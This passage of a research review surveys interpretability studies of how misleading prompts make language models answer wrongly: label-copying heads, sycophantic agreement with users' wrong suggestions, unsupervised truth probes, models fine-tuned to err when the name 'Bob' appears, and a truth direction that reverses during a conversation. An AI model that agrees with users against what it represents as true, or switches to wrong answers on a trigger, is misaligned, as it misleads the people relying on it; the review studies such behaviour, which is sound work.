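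### Heads that copy the wrong label

Halawi and colleagues removed the late layers' attention heads and feed-forward components separately to find out which do the harm. With permuted labels, GPT-J scored 47.58% without its late attention heads, almost as high as without the late layers altogether. It scored 37.97% without its late feed-forward components, barely higher than the full model. Only attention heads can fetch a label from an earlier example, so this result is expected if the harm comes from copying labels.

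Researchers already knew of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Halawi and colleagues looked for a more abstract version that they call false induction heads. One of their prompts lists words with wrong categories, so that "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" are all labeled "sport". When the model reaches "beet", a false induction head attends to labels in the earlier examples, and more strongly to those that follow inputs of the same class, here the other vegetables. It then raises the score of the label it finds, "sport".

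A prefix-matching score measures the first two of these steps for each head. It compares how much attention the head gives to the two groups of labels:

score = (attention to labels after same-class inputs) − (attention to labels after other inputs) / (number of labels − 1)

Suppose there are three possible labels and a head gives 60% of its attention to the labels of other vegetables and 20% to the remaining labels. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that gives 30% to the labels of each class scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. Halawi and colleagues show the scores for three models, and in all three the scores are low in the early layers and rise around the critical layer.

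The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J make up about 1% of its heads. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the gap between correct and permuted examples by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, with only a small loss of accuracy on correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it. The result is more convincing because Halawi and colleagues had chosen the heads using only the toy vegetable task, which is not among the 14 datasets. Removing all the heads after layer 16 reduced the average gap by 40%, so these five seem to account for much of late attention's effect on the gap.

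To check the third step, they applied the readout to each head's own output. On average, the five heads raised the permuted label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The result shows which label the heads promote, but 6.5 is not the amount by which a head moves the final margin, because the calculation normalises each head's output separately and so inflates small outputs.

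Halawi and colleagues point out that zeroing can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to a head's role. If a head's output is usually far from zero, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They suggest replacing the output with its average instead. Errors introduced by zeroing might explain part of the 61% of the gap that remains, and so might heads that the search missed.

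This mechanism relies on the same kind of internal signal as consistent flipping. A false induction head can find the labels of other vegetables only if something in the residual stream marks "beet" as a vegetable. With flipped true/false questions, it would similarly have to pick out the other true claims to copy their NO.

A model given permuted labels might learn a new code, in which "Positive" means negative, without any conflict with the words' usual meaning. Halawi and colleagues tested this on film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Late layers still lowered accuracy, but the early exit did better than chance only with the original words. So the correct answer in the middle layers comes from the labels' ordinary meaning, which the model learned in training. With arbitrary labels, the model has no such answer for the late layers to override.

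### What the logit lens can miss

All of these layer-by-layer curves rely on the logit lens, which can fail in layers that use different coordinates from the last one. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B and fails to give plausible ones for the BLOOM models.

This matters little for the correct answers that the lens decodes from GPT-J at layer 16, but it matters for the early layers. Where the lens can decode very little, accuracy will be near chance whichever examples the prompt contains, so the two curves will agree even if the false examples have already changed the model's internal state. Their agreement before the critical layer is therefore weak evidence that the false examples have had no effect by then.

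The tuned lens addresses this weakness by learning a translation for each layer. Its predictions are closer to the final layer's than the logit lens's are, and the features that most influence them also influence the model itself. The translation is trained on ordinary text, without the task's labels, so unlike a probe it cannot learn to solve the task itself. Repeating the permuted-label experiment with the tuned lens revealed overthinking in further models, including the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, which shows that the effect is not specific to the logit lens.

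### When only one example is wrong

The prompts in these experiments contain many false examples, but Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted only one example per prompt in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. They tested four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on inferring an arithmetic operation from worked examples and on learning invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and it still lowered accuracy when the prompt also contained seven correct examples. When the wrong example made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer to a wrong one, 81% of the new answers followed the corrupted rule.

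Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect each possible rule. With one corrupted example in the prompt, the probes found both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers. They also asked the model to name the rule instead of applying it, so that they could use the logit lens to read each rule's probability at each layer. Neither rule had a noticeable probability until late in the network, when both probabilities rose together. At the last layer the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and zero when all the examples were correct.

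The model encodes two rules side by side, and they compete. The correct rule stays ahead in almost every layer where the lens gives a readable value, so the average curves contain no reversal. A late reversal may still occur on the prompts that the model gets wrong, which these figures do not show separately. Jiao and colleagues also chose tasks on which the models perform at chance without examples. The model has therefore just learned the correct rule from the prompt, and the experiment does not show whether earlier knowledge would also persist beside a corrupted rule.

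They also found two kinds of heads. The first kind, in early and middle layers, attends strongly to one position in the list of examples and changes its output sharply when that example is wrong. The second kind, in late layers, lowers its support for the correct rule. Removing five to ten heads of either kind raised accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but never by more than 2% in Qwen3-4B. Removing the early heads also weakened the effect of the late ones, so what looks like a late decision is partly caused by earlier layers.

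### Suggested answers

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models of about 7 billion parameters each on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed one of the wrong options was correct. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

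In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens shows no clear preference among the options in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct option pulls ahead if the user has stated no belief, and the suggested option pulls ahead if the user has stated one. On these curves, the suggestion prevents the correct answer from forming. Wang and colleagues describe truth as overridden in their title, but they also observe that when the user gives an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer".

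Wang and colleagues describe a second stage, in which the model's representations diverge more deeply after the preference has shifted. They measure this divergence as the difference between the logit lens's output distributions with and without the opinion. That measure describes what the readout would produce from each layer, so a truth signal outside the readout's directions could survive this stage without affecting the measure.

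Correlations between layers and answers cannot establish causation, so researchers also use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt and save an internal vector, such as the residual stream at the last position after a given layer. Then they run the model on a second prompt and replace the corresponding vector with the saved one. If the answer changes to that of the first run, the vector carries the information that distinguishes the two answers. Unlike zeroing, patching inserts a state that the model produced on a similar prompt.

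Wang and colleagues found that inserting Llama-3.1-8B's state from a neutral run into a run with an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they patched at layer 32 of 32, and in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27 of 28. The state at such a late layer goes almost directly into the readout, so swapping it mostly swaps the answers themselves and gives little evidence about where the change began.

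Chen and colleagues patched every layer. They kept only science, medicine and engineering questions that a model answered correctly on its own, even after a change in the order of letters or options, and that it got wrong once the user had stated a wrong belief. They express the effect of a patch as a fraction. If Δ is the lead of the original answer over the new one, measured in logits, then

recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ without the opinion − Δ with the opinion)

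For example, if the correct letter leads by 4 in the neutral run and trails by 2 in the run with the opinion, a patch that gives it a lead of 1 has a recovery of (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

To distinguish when an opinion arrives from when the model retrieves an answer, they also built a comparison run with no opinion, in which the correct option and a wrong one swap letters. The correct letter changes, say from D to B, only because the text of the correct option is now next to B. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching from the neutral run into this comparison run has almost no effect before layer 17, where the effect jumps, whereas patching into the run with the opinion begins to have an effect around layer 12.

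So the opinion reaches the last position about five layers before the model retrieves an answer there. The logit lens result is consistent with this, since the correct letter has a probability of 0.23 at layer 16, against 0.25 for a random guess. Patching should still have detected an answer stored in a form the lens cannot read, at least if later layers used it. Chen and colleagues found the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On this evidence, a wrong suggestion changes which answer the model retrieves, rather than replacing one it already has at the last position.

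A few early heads transmit the user's opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of them with those from the neutral run reduced the share of sycophantic answers in Llama from 100% (the questions were chosen because the model answered them sycophantically) to 13.5%. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for instance as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. They are not induction heads, since none of the ten strongest met both of the usual criteria, which are attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one and raising the score of that following token. The mechanism therefore differs from the label copying that Halawi and colleagues described.

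Chen and colleagues moved the output of an opinion head to an unrelated question. This raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving the output of an answer-retrieving head did. An opinion head therefore seems to carry something like a pointer to the option the user favours, and the pointer has little meaning in another prompt.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different cue. Their prompts contain a short passage that argues for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. In four families of open models, they found a few middle-layer attention heads that copy whichever option they attend to. Persuasion works mainly by shifting these heads' attention to the wrong option. In Llama-3, the most important head is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues place the start of answer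 retrieval.

The output of this head falls into four clusters, one per option. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the correct cluster to the wrong one. Sun and colleagues infer from this jump that persuasion does not gradually erode the model's confidence. The jump is weaker evidence than it seems, because a head that copies one of four options will produce one of four outputs regardless of how that option was selected. Confidence could still erode gradually in the earlier computation that directs the head's attention.

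### Other cues, and the role of training

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven misleading cues in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families. Besides suggested answers, the cues include wrong worked examples, irrelevant facts and a fake earlier reply in which the assistant chose a wrong option. The researchers used only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. For each cue, they averaged the model's final-position states over the questions where the cue swayed its answer and over those where it did not, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction.

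This direction distinguished the two groups on datasets that Gupta and colleagues had not used to find it, with a mean AUC between 0.69 and 0.82 depending on the model. The signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through the network, and in Llama it again peaked at layer 17. Subtracting the direction from the states restored 7% to 20% of the lost answers at a strength that left at least 90% of the correct ones intact. Subtracting a random direction at the same strength restored less than 5%.

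These results are consistent with a decision that forms in the middle or later layers, but they do not show whether the correct answer is still present there. The direction separates cases where the model gives in from cases where it holds firm, and the claims may be equally true in both groups. Near the layer where the model retrieves its answer, the direction may also reflect a choice the model has already made. The modest recovery is evidence against the simple view that the correct answer remains intact and can be recovered by removing a single bias.

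Instruction tuning has a large effect on how often models give in. In four of the five families, the base model gave in on less than 4% as many questions as the tuned version. Chen and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads are the same before and after tuning, but the average effect of the ten strongest is more than twice as large in the tuned model. Tuning hardly changed the heads that retrieve answers.

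The results of Gupta and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Halawi and colleagues, who tested mostly base models and found that they readily followed false demonstrations. In the Gupta tests, wrong examples swayed the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2 questions and failed to sway it on 775, whereas they swayed the tuned version on 1,091 and failed to sway it on 957. The kind of example probably explains the difference. Halawi and colleagues used permuted class labels, which follow a consistent rule that a base model can pick up from the prompt. Gupta and colleagues used wrong option letters on unrelated questions, which give it much less of a pattern to continue.

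### Whether the correct answer survives the suggestion

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that a suggestion can erase the correct answer. They added a hint to medical licensing questions, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, a physician's wrong hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year student reduced accuracy much less. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a user's claimed expertise hardly mattered. In their prompts, users described themselves before the question, while the medical hints came after the question and reported a third person's opinion.

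Joswin and colleagues tested for erasure by training probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, then applying them, unchanged, to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint had flipped Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28. That is far below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the probes were mostly reading another letter, presumably the hinted one. A nonlinear probe also failed, so Joswin and colleagues conclude that the model had erased the correct answer rather than stored it in a different form.

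The conclusion is too strong. Both probes were frozen, and only refitting them on hinted runs could have ruled out that the correct answer was stored in a new form. The probes also predict an option letter. Late in the network, the state at the last position must contain the letter the model is about to output, which on flipped questions is by definition the hinted letter. The old choice of letter may therefore disappear while the medical knowledge behind it remains.

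The apparent override occurs at the layers where an answer first becomes readable, which supports this reading. Joswin and colleagues find that the hinted letter overtakes the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, and they describe this as the point where authority overrides the answer. Chen and colleagues find that the logit lens first shows any clear answer at the same layers in these two models.

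One medical question describes a diabetic patient who has gone three days without insulin and asks for the expected urine values. When allowed to reason before answering, Gemma correctly derived a low pH, low bicarbonate and high ammonium, both with and without the physician's hint. With the hint, it then chose option C, which lists high bicarbonate, so the error came in matching the values to an option. The models also went wrong in other ways, and in some cases the reasoning itself changed to justify the hint.

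Chen and colleagues also studied vaguer pressure, in which the user only asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. A largely different set of heads responds to this, and several of them strongly encode the correct answer while the model is abandoning it. They infer that these heads suppress the answer. In this case a correct answer is present first and then abandoned, as the override account requires. But the conversation already contains the model's first answer, so the heads may be picking it up from the text without the model evaluating the question again.

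*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a truth signal persists. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same small set of attention heads signals that a statement is wrong, both when the model assesses it alone and when a user presses the model to agree. Silencing these heads in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy moved only from 69% to 70%. Silencing them should have made little difference if the signal were already lost under user pressure.

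The findings of Pandey and of Joswin and colleagues are compatible. A model could represent that the user's claim is wrong and still have only the hinted letter in its final state, because rejecting the claim does not determine which of the other three options is right.

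## The view that an internal truth signal survives misleading prompts

If a signal that separates true claims from false ones survives a misleading prompt, a probe could recover the right answer even where changing the threshold cannot. Researchers have found such signals under several misleading conditions. The clearest results come from models fine-tuned to make errors. It is much less certain that models use everything the probes find.

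### A probe fitted without labels

An ordinary probe learns from human-labelled claims, so it inherits people's mistakes and cannot learn from questions nobody can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. A truth signal should therefore give them opposite values, and the paper's method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's states that does so.

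The method turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Is copper a metal? Yes" and "Is copper a metal? No". One of them is true, but the method doesn't require a label for which one. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its internal state at the last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in Yes and the other in No. A probe that detected only this word would give the two states in every pair opposite values, regardless of the facts. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of all the Yes states from each Yes state, and the mean of all the No states from each No state. They do this separately for each prompt wording, which also removes any constant offset that a prompt adds to every state.

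The probe maps each normalised state to a probability p that the text is true, using a weighted sum and a logistic function. Writing p⁺ for the text that ends in Yes and p⁻ for the one that ends in No, the loss for each pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence term, which contains the minimum, penalizes this, because it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if both probabilities were 0.5, and 1 if both were zero. The probe's final probability for Yes is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in this example.

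The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues compute accuracy under both labelings and report the higher figure, so a truth signal that reversed under a misleading prompt would still look intact. Some probes do reverse under some prompts.

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, the unsupervised probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own scores with a threshold that balances the two answers. The probe's accuracy also varied about half as much across prompt wordings. A supervised probe reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised one found only part of what a linear probe can decode.

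### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues then put a fixed list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt, including one that places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Only one of the six models, UnifiedQA, clearly became less accurate. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads a text, and a decoder, which writes the answer.

| How the answer is obtained in UnifiedQA | Accuracy without the prefix (%) | Accuracy with the prefix (%) |
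|---|---|---|
| Model's own scores, balanced threshold | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| Contrast-consistent search, encoder states | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Contrast-consistent search, decoder states | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Supervised probe | 89.8 | 90.1 |

The threshold is already corrected, so a shifted threshold cannot explain the model's loss of 9.5 points. The encoder probe's score did not fall, while the score of the decoder probe, which is closer to the output, fell by 7.5 points. This resembles the damage in late layers that Halawi and colleagues found with permuted labels. However, the two probes are not strictly comparable, because the candidate answer enters through the encoder for one and through the decoder for the other.

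The result depends on a single model. In the other five, the accuracy of the model's own scores changed by −2.8 to +3.2 points. In one of them, DeBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, while that of the model's own scores fell by only 0.8.

It is also unclear whether the prefix misleads UnifiedQA because it contains false answers. Burns and colleagues got similar results with correct answers in the prefix, and they suggest that the prefix may reduce accuracy just because it is unlike the model's usual input. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can stay accurate when a prompt makes the model's answers less accurate, but it is weak evidence about the effect of false demonstrations.

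### Other features that satisfy the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Their proof starts with any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a probe gives h to the text that ends in Yes and 1 − h to the text that ends in No. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has a loss of zero, although it answers every question according to whether the number of words is even.

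A further theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Under a symmetric version of the loss, which Farquhar and colleagues use, any probe can be converted into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss. The conversion replaces both of the probe's probabilities with 1 − p wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen answers. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from Yes to No. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, so the consistency term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same because the loss is symmetric.

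These theorems don't show that the method finds such probes in practice. A linear probe can detect only properties that lie along a direction in the model's states, and which one it finds depends on how prominent each is. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random after each review. Contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Two simpler methods that look for the most prominent grouping of the states did the same.

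Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could have detected whether Alice's word matches the label at the end of the text, rather than an opinion. Exactly one text in each pair has a match, so detecting the match is enough to satisfy the loss.

In another experiment, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the same wrong answer Alice would. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

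This objection does not apply to the UnifiedQA result, because the prefix is the same for every question and so adds no feature that distinguishes them. A user's suggestion can add one, because it differs from question to question. Contrast-consistent search is therefore least trustworthy on prompts that contain such suggestions, where a method that needs no labels would be most useful.

The Alice experiment nevertheless gives some support to the view that the truth signal survives. Alice's opinion was more prominent in the model's internal states than the sentiment of the review, but within each of the two groups defined by her opinion, the states still formed visible subgroups by sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues also report that a supervised probe worked well in all their experiments.

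### Models trained to err when "Bob" appears

Because the model is usually right under neutral prompts, a probe trained on labeled correct answers may learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. A researcher can distinguish between the two by freezing the probe and applying it where the model answers wrongly.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 12 + 34 = 56.

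The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe that imitates Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them, which is an AUC of about 0.85 given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.89. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, the probe recovered 75%. The share recovered tended to be larger in more capable base models.

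These figures depend on choosing the right layer. In the middle layers, the frozen probes' outputs mostly still matched the truth, but in later layers some matched the model's wrong answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at the best layer. This choice requires no data from Bob's prompts.

The correct answer is still present in the late layers. On the hard questions, a probe refitted on Bob's prompts with correct labels reached an AUC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. A frozen probe fails there because its direction no longer tracks the truth, although the information is still available along another direction.

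Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Bob's wrong labels, then applied them to Alice's prompts. The probes did not simply switch to the model's correct answers. This suggests that the models represent the wrong answer as well as the correct one under both names, and that the name determines which one the models output.

Contrast-consistent search did worse than the supervised probes. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on a mixture of all the prompts, which a method without labels should be able to use. The objection from Farquhar and colleagues predicts this kind of failure, since a mixture contains more features that could satisfy the loss.

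### Whether fine-tuned errors resemble prompt-induced ones

A quirky model and a misled one both answer wrongly because of something in the prompt that is irrelevant to the truth. But the fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers under Alice's name, so it may have strengthened the truth signal while teaching the error. It also adjusted the weights only through a small number of added parameters. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's share on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that leaves out the largest model.

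Some of the errors also depend on the correct answer. For example, a model more or less has to compute the correct sum to accept only sums whose first digit is one too high. This cannot explain the whole result, however. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's label depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". A model could apply that rule without judging how the sentences relate, yet the best probe recovered 98% of the gap.

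The more important difference is that the name Bob contains no information about any answer, while a user's wrong suggestion points to a specific one. With Bob in the prompt, the model can judge a claim as usual and then apply the trained rule. In the models that Chen and colleagues patched, a user's suggestion arrives before the model has retrieved its own answer, so it can interfere with the retrieval. A name has no obvious way to do that. Quirky models are good evidence that a truth signal can survive in a model that answers wrongly, but they are closer to a model instructed to lie than to one misled by a suggestion.

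### Separate probes for the correct and the chosen answer

Models that were not trained to err also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what they answer. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same internal states. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Both are often accurate, so a single state can contain both the right answer and the wrong answer the model is about to give.

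The size of the gap depends on the kind of question. It is large on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. On most benchmarks of academic or scientific knowledge, the probe scores within half a point of the model. This agrees with Villuri and colleagues' finding that output margins can contain most of the information a probe finds.

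Park and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Each probe assigns one score to each option, and their method makes the smallest change to the internal state that gives the prediction probe the scores of the knowledge probe. If W_know and W_pred are the weights of the two probes, the new state h′ must satisfy (leaving out the constant terms)

W_pred · h′ = W_know · h

The method leaves everything outside the prediction probe's directions unchanged. The results below are for a version that intervenes at six layers.

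| Model and benchmark | Model's accuracy (%) | Knowledge probe (%) | Model after realignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ (age) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8k (arithmetic) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |

Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose most of the way to the probe's, while Qwen achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The gap between probe and model was smaller in larger models but remained at 14 billion parameters, where the knowledge probe reached 85.8% on TruthfulQA and the model 71.6%. Realignment raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%.

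Park and colleagues conclude that many errors occur because the model fails to use knowledge it has. The improvement after realignment supports this less strongly than it appears to. The method writes the probe's output into directions that influence the answer, so accuracy should rise whenever the probe is more accurate than the model. In principle, using the output of an unrelated classifier would have the same effect. The experiment shows that the prediction directions affect the model's answer, but not that the model ever relies on the knowledge directions.

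The knowledge probe may also have learned which kinds of answer are marked correct in a benchmark. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the answer cannot be determined. Llama chose this option in only 13% to 27% of cases, compared with 38% to 51% for the probe. A probe trained on BBQ labels can learn to favour that option without using any information about the people in the question. Probes trained on one benchmark often transferred poorly to others, which also suggests that they do not all detect one general truth signal. Some probes did transfer between similar tasks. For example, realignment with probes from TruthfulQA raised the agreement between Llama's answers and the knowledge probe on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points.

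None of these experiments added a misleading cue to the prompt. The questions themselves tend to elicit a misconception or a stereotype, so the results show that a model's answer can contradict information decodable from its internal representations, but not that this information remains decodable when the prompt suggests a wrong answer.

### Decodable and used

As Halawi and colleagues pointed out, a probe can succeed whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers usually test for use by changing the state along the probe's direction and checking whether the answer changes. Mallen and colleagues reflected the states of their quirky models across the plane that separates the probe's two classes, which reverses the probe's classification and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Directions computed as the difference between the average states for true and false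 claims affected the answers much more than directions from logistic regression. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where frozen probes generalise best. Mallen and colleagues caution that later layers may simply process altered states poorly.

This test is harder to interpret if the override account is right and later layers override the truth signal. Changing the signal under a misleading prompt may then not change the answer, but the same would happen if the model did not use the signal at all. A convincing case needs to show that the same direction influences answers under neutral prompts and still separates true from false claims under misleading ones.

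Pandey comes closest to this view. To find the relevant attention heads, he compared their outputs for true and false statements, then for prompts in which the user holds a correct or a mistaken belief. The two comparisons used different facts. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 most responsive heads were the same in both. Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67%.

He also tested whether the models use the signal. The difference between a model's average states when the user is mistaken and when the user is correct gives a direction that marks the user's error. Removing this direction from the states raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. These models evidently use the signal to avoid agreeing with mistaken users. This evidence is unusually direct and covers larger models than most work on the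 subject.

Pandey's stronger claim is that models register the error and agree anyway. The interventions do not establish this, because they show what happens when a model that usually resists false beliefs loses the signal. Gemma-2-2B resisted in 72% of cases before Pandey silenced its shared heads. Even if the signal were strong in those cases and weak or absent in the 28% where the model agreed, silencing the heads would still increase agreement. Testing the claim would require measuring the signal only on prompts where the model agrees with a false belief.

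Gemma-2-2B's factual accuracy hardly changed without these heads, which Pandey takes as evidence that they control deference and not knowledge. But the heads also respond to isolated false statements, which the model can apparently judge without them. This response may therefore be a signal that can be decoded but that the model doesn't need. The same check is uninformative in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy was 50% both with and without the heads, no better than guessing on a balanced true/false test.

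A comparison of two Llama models fits the idea that a signal can persist while its influence changes. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and its rate of sycophantic agreement is 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model. It has a similar number of shared heads among the top 72 (51, compared with 57). Removing the direction that marks the user's error increased agreement by 27 points in the newer model and by 10.5 in the older one. The newer model may have learned to act on a signal that the older one already had. At this size, however, replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages did not reliably increase agreement, so the signal probably also reaches the output through other heads.

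## The view that the prompt changes the truth representation itself

On the readout and override accounts, a model computes whether a claim is true, and the prompt then distorts or replaces the result. On a third account, the prompt changes the internal states that separate true claims from false ones, so there is no fixed result. Even a good probe for the original truth direction would then misclassify claims. The strongest evidence is that, in some conversations, the truth direction of a 27-billion-parameter model reverses for the topic under discussion but not for general facts.

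### A truth direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions. To balance yes and no answers, they had a language model write questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They filtered the questions by hand. One set covers general facts that no conversation should change, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Other sets cover the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

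The model receives each question twice, once followed by Yes and once by No, and the researchers record its internal state as it processes the answer word. They fit a probe on 90% of the general questions to predict whether the supplied answer is factually correct, which gives them a factuality direction. Because the researchers supply both answers, they can see how the model represents an answer it would not give.

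They call their summary score a margin too, but unlike the output margin m, it compares the probe's scores φ for the factual answer a⁺ and the non-factual answer a⁻, summed over all questions:

M = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If the probe gives the sound question a score of 3 with No and −2 with Yes, that question adds 5 to M. When M is negative, the non-factual answers score higher overall. A shifted threshold can't make M negative, because an offset shared by both answers cancels in the subtraction. A preference for the word Yes also cancels, since Yes is the factual answer to half the questions.

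In the first experiment, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow. The announcement alone weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers to new questions, and M was negative after the two examples. A direction for ethical judgments, fitted in the same way, also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues did not conclude from this that the model's representation of the facts had changed. Training encourages models to answer factually, so the probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which changes on opposite day. The researchers therefore refitted the probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always using the true answers as labels. A probe that detects only the expected answer would fail on half of this data.

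They applied the new direction to two scripted conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, factual answers to general questions still scored higher than non-factual ones, but M became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way.

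| Questions | Accuracy in an empty prompt (%) | On opposite day (%) | After the consciousness conversation (%) | After the chakra conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakra result is clearer than the qualia result, because people can dispute whether a model experiences qualia. General facts also kept their order while claims about chakras lost theirs, so the conversation did not reverse the whole direction.

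### Layers, roles and stories

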